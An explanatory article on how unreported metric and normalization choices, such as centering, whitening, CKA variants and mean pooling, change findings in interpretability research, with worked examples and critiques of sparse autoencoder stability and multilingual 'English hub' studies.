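# How unreported metric and normalization choices change the conclusions of alignment research

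## What happens to the data before a similarity score is reported

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to check whether they do. Much of this work produces a number, such as how similar two models are internally, how much of a model's behavior a proposed explanation reproduces, or how highly a model trained on human preferences scores an answer. To compute such a number, researchers choose a metric, which is the formula they use. They also choose how to normalize the data beforehand or the result afterwards, for example by subtracting an average, dividing by a length, or picking the point that counts as zero.

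These steps can reverse a finding, yet papers often describe them in half a line or omit them because they seem routine. The arithmetic behind such a reversal is simple enough to do by hand.

### Representations, and why researchers compare them

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer computes for an input is called the network's representation, or activation, of that input at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks these lists into a matrix with one row for each of the N inputs and one column for each of the layer's D neurons. An analyst can average down a column, which gives one neuron's mean over all inputs, or along a row, which gives one input's mean over all neurons.

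Two models can give the same outputs from quite different internal states, so comparing their representations helps answer questions that behavior alone can't. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with the same design learn similar representations from different random starting points, and whether the layers of one design correspond to those of another. Such comparisons matter in practice for alignment because a discovery about one model may carry over to another that represents its inputs similarly. Likewise, a safeguard built in English may work in Bengali if the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly.

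### One pair of vectors, several answers

The Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v, written ‖u − v‖, is the straight-line distance between them, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity depends only on their directions.

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The angle is measured at the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, so shifting the data, for example by subtracting the mean, can change the cosine.

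The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an inner product of 100 − 1 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, and they look nearly identical. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have cosine 0 and look unrelated. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), from the original vectors instead gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have cosine −1 and are exact opposites. The Euclidean distance is 2 in all three cases, but the division leaves it unchanged only because the vectors have the same first coordinate.

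Three standard treatments generalize these steps to a whole dataset with mean vector μ:

- Centering subtracts the mean from every vector: x becomes x − μ.
- Standardization centers and then divides each coordinate j by its own standard deviation: xⱼ becomes (xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ.
- Whitening centers and then applies a matrix W that makes all directions uncorrelated and of equal variance: x becomes W(x − μ), with W C Wᵀ equal to the identity matrix.

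The C in the last formula is the covariance matrix, the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, obtains W by factoring C into a product AAᵀ and inverting A. Cholesky, PCA and ZCA whitening use different factorizations, but their results differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they all give the same cosines.

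The two vectors alone can't show this because both have a first coordinate of 10, so that coordinate's standard deviation is zero and we can't divide by it. Adding (6, −1) and (6, −3) to the dataset fixes this and changes the mean to (8, −1). The results for the original pair are as follows.

| Treatment | First vector | Second vector | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | 2 |
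| Centering | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.71 | 2 |
| Standardization | (1, 1.41) | (1, 0) | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Whitening (Cholesky) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

The centered cosine between the two vectors was −1 in the previous example and is 0.71 here. The vectors are the same, but the mean subtracted from them was computed from a different set of data. "We centered the data" is therefore an incomplete description unless the paper also says which data was used to compute the mean.

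"Whitening" also refers to more than one operation. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes the covariance as the average of hhᵀ without subtracting the mean from the representation h. This average is a covariance only when the mean is zero. For the four vectors above, this version gives the pair a cosine of 0.67, while ordinary whitening gives 0. Feucht points out that ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, also uses an uncentered matrix. ROME multiplies by the full inverse of that matrix, whereas ZCA whitening uses the inverse square root.

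Pearson correlation, the familiar measure of linear association, is a cosine as well. It is the cosine after each vector has lost its own mean:

r(u, v) = cos(u − ū, v − v̄)

where ū is the average of u's own coordinates. The coordinates of (10, 1) average 5.5, which leaves (4.5, −4.5). Those of (10, −1) average 4.5, which leaves (5.5, −5.5). The correlation is 1. (With two coordinates it can only be 1 or −1, so the example is extreme.) Centering subtracts the average of each column and gave −1; this correlation subtracts the average of each row and gives 1. The word "correlation" in a methods section may mean either operation, because an analyst can just as well correlate one neuron's values across many inputs, and that does remove the column average.

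### Anisotropy in current models

Pairs like (10, 1) and (10, −1) are common in practice. Inside trained language models, most representations point roughly the same way, a tendency researchers call anisotropy. They usually measure it as the average cosine between random pairs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports values for 21 language models, from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in several others, including Qwen3-8B. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports the average cosine between unrelated questions: 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B, 0.87 in Llama-3.3-70B, between 0.91 and 0.93 in three Qwen3.5 models, and 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Models trained on program code are also anisotropic. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026)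 reports an average cosine of 0.74 for CodeLlama and 0.94 for StarEncoder, even at the layer where the representations spread out most.

*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports the most extreme value. It studies Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward as it reads. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, from cats to quantum mechanics, the final summaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When the same model's outputs for the individual words were averaged over each sentence instead, the figure was 0.45. The score therefore depends on which vectors a researcher takes from the model, as well as on the model itself.

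A common shift explains much of this. Suppose that every representation is a shared vector μ plus a deviation e of its own, and that the deviations of unrelated inputs are roughly at right angles to each other and to μ. The inner product of two representations is then about ‖μ‖² and the squared length of each is about ‖μ‖² + ‖e‖², so

average cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖e‖²)

An average cosine similarity of 0.99 means that the shared vector is about ten times as long as a typical deviation from it, as in the worked example. Centering removes the shared vector and brings the average close to zero.

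Centering does not remove every form of anisotropy. Representations can also vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest, wherever their mean lies. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes the two properties by reporting both the average cosine and IsoScore, a measure that a shift of the mean does not affect. Holmström and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. In Qwen3-8B, two directions hold 98% of the variance at the layer where languages appear to share most, whereas OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 directions to reach the same share. Centering would therefore correct most of the anisotropy in OPT-6.7B, but two directions would still dominate any inner product in Qwen3-8B.

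Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect of the model. The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models are among the most anisotropic that Holmström and colleagues tested, and they are also the best at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that anisotropy may reflect a useful reduction in dimension. But it makes it hard for researchers to tell whether a cosine of 0.95 means anything.

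Researchers correct for anisotropy in several ways, which are not interchangeable. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, compute every metric after centering the vectors, citing anisotropy as one reason. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* corrects the scores rather than the vectors. It subtracts the average cosine of unrelated questions from each score, then divides by one minus that average. For Qwen3-30B-A3B the divisor is 0.0209, so the correction magnifies every difference, including noise, about 48 times.

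### Comparing whole networks: RSA and linear CKA

A cosine compares two vectors in one space, but two different networks do not share a space. Neuron 12 of one has no counterpart in the other, and the networks may not even have the same number of neurons. Neuroscientists had this problem when they tried to relate computer models to brain recordings, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a solution. For each system, the method builds a table of the distances between its responses to every pair of inputs. It then compares the tables, which have the same size and labels whatever the systems are made of.

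RSA(X, Y) = correlation between the pairwise distances in X and the pairwise distances in Y

N inputs give N(N − 1)/2 distances for each of the two representations. The correlation between the two sets of distances is usually Spearman's, which compares their rank order and ignores their size. The term RSA does not specify which distance or correlation was used. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, a comparison of vision models with the visual cortex, used 96 images and took one minus the Pearson correlation as the distance. Other studies use Euclidean or cosine distance. Centering the data first changes cosine distances but not Euclidean ones.

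Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, works with inner products where RSA uses distances. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for neural networks, and its linear form is the most common. Let X and Y hold the two networks' representations of the same inputs, with every column centered. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the length ‖ ‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula equals the cosine between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the inner products between inputs in each network. It runs from 0 to 1.

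The centering step is easy to miss because the formula for linear CKA does not show it. Kornblith and colleagues state it once, as an assumption about the matrices. Suppose one network represents four inputs as (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1), (10, −1), which groups the first with the third. Another represents them as (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, −1), which groups the first with the second. The two groupings are uncorrelated, and linear CKA is 0 when the matrices are centered. Without centering, the same formula gives 0.9999.

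In their comparison of multilingual models, Holmström and colleagues found that CKA hardly distinguishes the 21 models, with scores between 0.58 and 0.73. They suggest that the shared direction of the representations inflates the scores. But a shared shift cannot inflate CKA as defined, because centering removes it first. The few directions that hold most of the variance are a likelier cause, because large coordinates dominate inner products even after centering. The advice to report anisotropy next to any similarity score holds under either explanation, but more centering would not help.

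The label "CKA" also covers several different computations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) collects the CKA implementations from five published code repositories and uses 12 names to distinguish them. The versions differ in how they measure similarity between inputs, how they estimate the alignment from a finite sample, and whether they report the cosine or the corresponding angle. Their scores vary widely on the same pair of datasets, and no simple change of scale converts one version into another.

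The table shows which changes to the representations affect each score and which do not, since both matter equally. For RSA and CKA, the change applies to only one of the two networks.

| Score | Add one vector to everything | Rotate the space | Multiply everything by one positive number | Rescale coordinates separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | same | same | changes | changes |
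| Cosine similarity | changes | same | same | changes |
| Pearson correlation of two inputs | changes | changes | same | changes |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, rank correlation | same | same | same | changes |
| RSA, cosine distance | changes | same | same | changes |
| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes |

The last column covers invertible linear maps, which stretch and shear the space in ways that a further map can undo. Linear CKA is unchanged only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, though it is sometimes taken to be unchanged by all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues limited it on purpose. They proved that a score which no invertible linear map can change is useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because it then gives the same result for every representation of full rank. They also observed that networks trained from different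 random starts agree in their directions of largest variance, and a score that discards the relative scale of directions does not reflect this agreement.

### Why no coordinate system is privileged

One could hope to escape these choices by leaving the data as the network produced them. The trouble is that the network's own coordinates are partly arbitrary. Suppose that a layer produces the representation h and that the next step multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Pick any invertible matrix D, replace h by Dh, and replace W by WD⁻¹. Then

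(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

and the output is what it was. Cain calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change of description that leaves every observable quantity alone. The cosine is a different matter. After the change it equals

uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) √(vᵀGv)), with G = DᵀD

which depends on D. In the worked example, dividing the coordinates by 10 and 1 moved the cosine from 0.98 to 0. If the next layer has weights (1, 1), it turns (10, 1) into 11. Change those weights to (10, 1), and the rescaled vector (1, 1) gives 11 as well. Nothing downstream would register that two nearly parallel vectors are now perpendicular.

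Cain tried this on two small trained networks. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the outputs moved by about 0.00001 and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two representations changed by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the average change was 0.05. The ten nearest neighbors of each input also changed. For the digits, the overlap score was 0.72, which is the number of neighbors two lists share divided by the number that appear on either list. Cain interprets this as a change in roughly 28% of neighbors, but two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight members, so about 16% of each list was replaced. This small error comes from dividing by all the neighbors on either list instead of the ten on one list.

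The argument holds exactly when the next operation is linear. Many networks apply a nonlinear step or rescale each vector to a fixed length between layers, and then far fewer choices of D can be undone. A stronger objection is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, does not treat all coordinate systems alike. In the linear case, it learns first along the directions of largest variance, as Kornblith and colleagues note. The coordinates of a trained network therefore carry some information about how it learned, even though its outputs do not determine them. But a raw cosine still does not justify a conclusion about what the network computes. Cain concludes that analysts should either use quantities that such changes of coordinates cannot alter, or choose their coordinates explicitly and report the choice. Whitening is one such choice, and it has its own consequences.

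### When a choice changes a conclusion

A null baseline is the average score a measure gives to two unrelated sets of data. In Llama-3.3-70B, two unrelated questions have a cosine of 0.87. The same score would be remarkable in a model where unrelated inputs averaged 0.1.

A processing step can change scores without changing conclusions. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, a study of how speech models represent vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) distinguish a choice's common effect, which shifts all the compared systems alike, from its differential effect, which shifts some more than others. Only the differential effect can change a ranking. They measure the common effect as the average shift across systems and the differential effect as the variance of the shift between systems.

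Two models can encode the same yes-or-no distinction and still get different similarity scores. If model A represents yes and no as (10, 1) and (10, −1), and model B as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the raw cosine between the two answers is 0.98 in A and 0 in B, so only B appears to separate them clearly. After centering, both models score −1. If their shifts had been equal, centering would have lowered both scores by the same amount and left the comparison unchanged. Real models have very unequal shifts, as the range from 0.79 to 0.98 for unrelated questions suggests. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B's vocabulary vectors are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic of the six models. Unequal shifts can therefore distort any comparison of uncentered scores across models.

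Some choices hardly affect the score, but only testing can show which ones. Interlingual local overlap (ILO), one of the scores Holmström and colleagues compared, counts how many of a word's nearest neighbors by cosine belong to other languages. In theory, a shift shared by the vectors could distort it badly. When the researchers recomputed ILO with centered data in all 21 models, it changed by 0.003 on average.

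### Three ways a choice escapes notice

A paper may report "cosine similarity" or "CKA" without saying whether a mean was subtracted from the data first, or which mean. Often the authors didn't knowingly make this choice because they used a software package's default. One sentence in the methods section would supply the missing information.

A paper may also describe one procedure while its code carries out another. For example, the paper may describe the activations as centered when the code never subtracts the mean. Even a careful reader of the methods section would then be wrong about what was computed. Cloos and colleagues remark that the differences between similarity measures often become apparent only in the code. Such mismatches can affect even researchers who reuse a method in good faith. Holmström and colleagues computed ILO on individual words and word pieces, whereas the program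 released by its inventors works on averages over whole sentences. Holmström and colleagues disclose this difference and report both versions. Someone who ran the released program and cited the paper for the definition would have no reason to mention it.

The remaining case is the hardest to object to: the paper states the choice and the code matches it, but nobody has tried the alternative. Holmström and colleagues disclose that ILO uses five neighbors, a setting taken from earlier work, and that they did not vary it systematically. They did vary the share of variance that one of their scores retains, repeating a key step at 90% instead of 98%, and the models still fell into the same two groups. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* goes further and computes its main quantity in four versions, with and without the correction for unrelated questions and with two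 ways of averaging. The size of the effect varies greatly across these versions, but its direction stays the same. Disclosure lets readers ask whether a result would hold under a different choice, but finding out requires rerunning the analysis.

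## Sparse autoencoders that looked stable: a missing centering step and a shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, reran a published analysis with a different starting point, and the advantage it had reported disappeared. The analysis concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers use to break a model's representations into parts that people can understand. The encoder of an SAE turns a representation x into a long list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of vectors from a learned dictionary D:

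x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Researchers call each dictionary vector, together with its coefficient, a feature. They interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that give it a large coefficient. One feature may respond to percent signs and another to adverbs such as "often".

### Why agreement between runs matters

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If features are the units a model computes with, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. A feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run.

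Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might make it possible to check that the model never lies. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that this hope assumes a single correct list, and tests whether SAEs find one. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

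A convincing interpretation does not show that a feature is stable across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. An automatic scoring method could still rate the explanations of these SAEs' features highly, but few features recurred from one seed to the next.

A feature that doesn't recur across runs isn't necessarily noise. In 96 SAEs trained on the real GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that almost never recurred lay in a region of the space that did recur. Different runs seem to have described the same region with different vectors.

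To measure agreement, an analyst first has to decide which features to compare, because feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 3,000 in another. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. For two dictionaries of m vectors each, the Hungarian-matched cosine distance is

H(D, D′) = the minimum, over all pairings π, of (1/m) Σᵢ [1 − cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))]

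A value of 0 means the dictionaries are the same apart from the order and length of their vectors. Some papers instead report the average cosine of the matched vectors, which is one minus this distance. Paulo and Belrose count the features whose encoder and decoder vectors are both matched to the same feature in the other dictionary with a cosine of at least 0.7.

The mean minimum cosine distance, which takes less compute, compares each vector with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, even if several vectors share that neighbor. Unrelated dictionaries score below 1 on this measure. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbor has a cosine of about 0.13, so the null baseline is a distance of about 0.87.

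### The archetypal remedy

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a way to make SAEs agree. The dictionary vectors of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each one must be a weighted average of points from the data. Averaging over hundreds of millions of points is impractical, so the method first runs k-means, an algorithm that groups the data into clusters and returns the mean of each cluster, its centroid. With the centroids as the rows of a matrix C, the dictionary is

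D = WC, where each row of W has non-negative entries that sum to 1

A relaxed version, D = WC + Λ, adds a small learned correction Λ, and a parameter δ limits its size.

Fel and colleagues tested the method on vision models, including DINOv2, where an ordinary SAE had an average matched cosine of 0.542 across runs that differed only in seed. The relaxed archetypal SAE reached 0.927 and reconstructed the data almost as well, with an R² (the share of variance reproduced) of 89.3%, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary SAE. In *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), a blog post about the work, the team wrote that retraining an ordinary SAE the next day replaces almost half of its concepts. They credited the improvement in stability to the geometric constraint.

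The paper also offers a proof of stability, but the bound is too loose to support the claim. For two datasets A and A′ that differ by at most ε, it limits the distance between two archetypal dictionaries of k vectors to

√k ε + 2√k · min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

When the data are identical, the first term is zero and only the second remains. But any two dictionaries of k unit-length vectors are within 2√k of each other, whether or not they are archetypal, and ‖A‖ is far larger than 1 for a dataset of realistic size, so support for the method has to come from the experiments.

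### The missing centering step

According to the paper, Fel and colleagues standardized the data, which includes subtracting the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the team's public notebook or software library. The usage example in the library's documentation, the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, doesn't show one either.

In their main text, Brzozowski and Chung conclude from this mismatch that the reported stability scores lack the correction. They make a narrower claim in the appendix, that the scores in the notebook lack it. The evidence supports only the narrower claim, because the notebook demonstrates the method on pictures of rabbits, and the team may have used other code for its large experiments.

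Without centering, the k-means centroids had an average cosine of 0.362 in Pythia-160M and 0.298 in DINOv2; with centering, both averages fell to about zero. Skipping centering could favor archetypal SAEs in particular, because their dictionary vectors are averages of centroids and so carry the same offset, while an ordinary SAE starts from random directions. The effect would then be differential, in the previous section's terms, and could change a ranking.

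How much could it have mattered? If all vectors have the same length and carry the same shift, and unrelated vectors have an average cosine of s, then

uncentered distance = (1 − s) × centered distance

The shift therefore reduces large distances much more than small ones. With s = 0.298, a distance of 1 becomes 0.70 and a distance of 0.1 becomes 0.07. Brzozowski and Chung write that any two centroids look 0.30 to 0.36 closer without centering, but this is true only of unrelated pairs.

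The archetypal score of 0.927 corresponds to a distance of 0.073. Dividing that by 0.702 gives a distance of 0.104, or an average cosine of 0.90, still far above the ordinary SAE's 0.542. This rough estimate uses the shift from the rabbit pictures, but it suggests that the missing step explains little of the reported advantage. Brzozowski and Chung measured the inflation on centroids, not on the matched scores of trained dictionaries, and they say their main conclusion does not depend on it.

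They also object to standardization because it gives weight to an arbitrary coordinate system. In their experiments, they centered the data without rescaling it. They report no run with the standardization that the original paper describes, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

### The shared starting point

The shared starting point is the larger problem. The code printed in Fel and colleagues' paper initially sets W to the identity matrix, so each dictionary vector starts as one of the centroids. Runs that use the same centroids therefore start with the same dictionary, and the distance between their dictionaries is zero before training. Their encoder weights and the order of the training data can still differ. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries. Fel and colleagues published this initialization but never varied it in their experiments.

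Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning that two runs end with similar solutions, from stabilization, meaning that runs that start out different become more similar. Only stabilization shows that the data lead different runs toward the same solution.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, they retrained the SAEs on centered data, both in the notebook's rabbit example and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Lower distances mean closer agreement.

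| SAE | Vision: distance | Vision: R² | Language: distance | Language: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal with the constraint removed, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, centroid start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Runs of archetypal SAEs agreed with each other more than runs of ordinary SAEs that started randomly. But removing the constraint while keeping the centroid start made the runs agree even more. Ordinary SAEs with the centroid start reached the same low distances. The last two rows match exactly because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge this, and the two rows should count as one result.

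The table has no archetypal SAE with a random start. Brzozowski and Chung tested that combination separately on Pythia-160M, drawing W and Λ at random for each run and tracking the mean minimum cosine distance during training. The archetypal runs began about 0.88 apart, close to the null baseline, and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By then, ordinary SAEs were about 0.17 apart. In this setting, the constraint did not help independent runs converge and appears to have slowed them down.

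When the archetypal runs shared their usual starting point, the distance stayed at zero throughout. Brzozowski and Chung argue that it could never have exceeded 2δ, but that limit applies only to the correction Λ, and the weights in W can also move. The limit was also loose, because δ was 1 in this experiment. In the table, archetypal runs with a shared start ended 0.170 apart on the same layer, although with different training data and the stricter Hungarian measure.

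The re-examination is also much smaller than the original study. It covers one class of images and one layer of one small language model, and it did not search over training settings. Its vision SAEs reached an R² of at most 0.573, compared with about 0.89 in the original. The archetypal SAE fitted the language data poorly, so better settings might change its stability too. The random-start test, the most direct evidence against the constraint, was run only on language, while the original claim was about vision.

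That test also kept the same centroids in every run. Natural alternatives would be to rerun k-means with a new seed or to start each run from a different selection of the 32,000 centroids Fel and colleagues had. They report a similar pattern of results after changing 5% or 10% of the data, which would be a stronger test if they recomputed the centroids each time.

Brzozowski and Chung also have a competing method, *Aligned Training* (2026), which fixes the inner product between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. They tracked its agreement throughout training, as they ask others to do, and found that its lead over standard SAEs grew.

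Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. On the present evidence, their 0.927 is not evidence that independent runs converge, because the runs were not independent in the part being compared. Whether archetypal SAEs would converge from separate starts at full scale is still open. The criticism does not affect the method's other results. For example, archetypal SAEs separated known objects in composite images more accurately, scoring about 95% on DINOv2 against 81% for an ordinary SAE.

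Shared starting points may have affected other work too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighboring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that the matching succeeded partly because of the shared seed.

### Which ordinary SAEs are more stable?

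Researchers also disagree about which kind of ordinary SAE gives more repeatable features. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. An L1 SAE is trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Paulo and Belrose found L1 SAEs more stable, even at similar levels of sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK SAEs more stable, with an average matched cosine of 0.82 versus 0.47 for L1 on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 versus 0.57 on the larger Gemma-2-2B.

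Tuning may explain part of the gap. Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest agreement for each type of SAE. For L1 on Pythia-160M, that setting was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. But on Gemma-2-2B the best penalty was in the middle of the range, and TopK still had higher agreement.

Dead features, which almost never activate, are another possible cause. They receive little training, so their vectors may stay near their random starting points and have no good match in another run. Song and colleagues report more dead features in their L1 SAEs than in their TopK SAEs, and their score includes every feature. In Fel and colleagues' comparison on DINOv2, neither type had dead features, and L1 was more stable (0.710, against 0.542 for TopK). Brzozowski and Chung note that people had already suggested dead features as an explanation in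 the public discussion of Paulo and Belrose's paper, but they don't try to settle the dispute.

Newer evidence also favors L1 on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of other runs. On GPT-2, with just over 60 active features per input, 81% of L1 features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. L1 was still more stable when both types explained about 86% of the variance, but it then needed 91 active features, while TopK needed 32.

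Recomputing Song and colleagues' scores without dead features would test the explanation directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) already uses such a filter, counting a feature as alive only if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

### Whitening the data before training

Preprocessing can change both what an SAE learns and how researchers score it. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) whitened the activations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training L1 and TopK SAEs. They reversed the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so the SAEs still had to reproduce the original activations.

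Reconstruction became slightly worse. The variance explained fell from 81% to 77% for L1 and from 84% to 79% for TopK. Interpretability scores rose, but much more consistently for L1:

| Score | L1 | L1, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of misleading associations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
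| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All three gains were statistically significant for L1, but only the first was for TopK. The abstract's claim of a consistent improvement therefore fits the L1 results better than the TopK results. The paper reports a 372% gain for L1 on the last score, but from a baseline near zero, and the whitened L1 SAE still scores below the TopK SAE without whitening.

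Brzozowski and Chung's objection to standardization doesn't apply to whitening. An invertible linear change of coordinates leaves fully whitened data the same up to a rotation or reflection, so the result doesn't depend on which coordinates the model uses. Whitening does complicate stability scores, because the dictionary vectors have different cosines in the whitened space than after conversion back to the original space. Two runs could therefore look more alike in one space than in the other.

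## Do models think in English or Python? Averaged vectors and the length of the text

Language models learn mostly from English text, yet they can answer in many languages. Several research groups have asked whether models do this by working in something close to English and switching to the required language only in the last layers. A related idea is that models trained on program code use Python as a hub for the other programming languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that the question matters for safety, because models may need separate safety training for each language if the languages don't share one internal representation.

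Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, argue that a measurement flaw produced some of the evidence for such hubs. They say the studies average the token vectors in each text and compare the averages by cosine, and that this cosine depends on the texts' length. Length does affect it, but their own formula implies the opposite bias from the one they describe, and most of the studies they criticize did not rely on this measure.

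### Averaging the tokens of a text

At each layer, a language model computes one vector per token. Two texts rarely have the same number of tokens, so researchers who want to compare them usually reduce each text to a single vector. Mean pooling does this by averaging:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Other options are to keep only the last token's vector, or to give later tokens more weight in the average.

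The number n differs systematically between languages. In the word list that Schut and colleagues used, an average English word takes 1.39 tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, a French one 2.03 and a German one 2.12. In Mixtral-8x22B, the average is 1.31 for English and 3.52 for Mandarin. Programming languages also differ in length, and in the data of *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, solutions to programming problems average about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. English and Python, the two proposed hubs, are therefore both unusually compact.

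### Why the cosine rises with length

Suppose again that each token's vector is a shared offset μ plus its own deviation. If the deviation is random and each of its d coordinates has variance σ², its squared length is about σ²d.

Averaging n tokens leaves μ unchanged, because every token contains it. The deviations partly cancel, and the squared length of their average is only about σ²d/n. As with single vectors, the inner product of two averaged texts is about ‖μ‖², so for texts of m and n tokens,

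cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / √[(‖μ‖² + σ²d/m)(‖μ‖² + σ²d/n)]

With m = n = 1, this is the formula for the average cosine of an anisotropic model. As either text gets longer, the denominator shrinks and the cosine rises toward 1, even though the texts share only the offset.

Mitra and Kumar checked this with random vectors, using d = 4,096, σ = 1 and an offset of length 10. For two texts of 100 tokens, σ²d/n is about 41, so the cosine is 100/(100 + 41), or 0.71. If the second text has only 30 tokens, its σ²d/n is about 137 and the cosine falls to 100/√(141 × 237), or 0.55.

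These values lie outside the conditions that the paper sets. It assumes that the offset is much longer than a typical deviation, but here the offset is 10 and a deviation is about 64. Two single tokens would have an average cosine of just 0.02, whereas Mitra and Kumar note that the figure in real models often exceeds 0.5. Applying the formula to other offsets gives very different results:

| Length of the offset | Two single tokens | 100 and 100 tokens | 100 and 30 tokens |
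|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |

The effect of length is largest at a moderate offset and disappears when the offset is zero or very large. The paper instead states that the effect grows with anisotropy, but its measure of anisotropy, σ²d/‖μ‖², gets smaller as the offset grows.

Even a small length effect can mislead. If the cosines in a study differ by only 0.02, a length effect of 0.01 may account for much of the variation.

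The description of the random-vector test also probably contains a misprint. It gives the second text 100/r tokens, with r between 0.3 and 1, which makes it longer than the first. The cosine would then fall from 0.79 to 0.71 as the lengths became more equal. With 100 × r tokens, the cosine would rise from 0.55 to 0.71, which fits the paper's account better.

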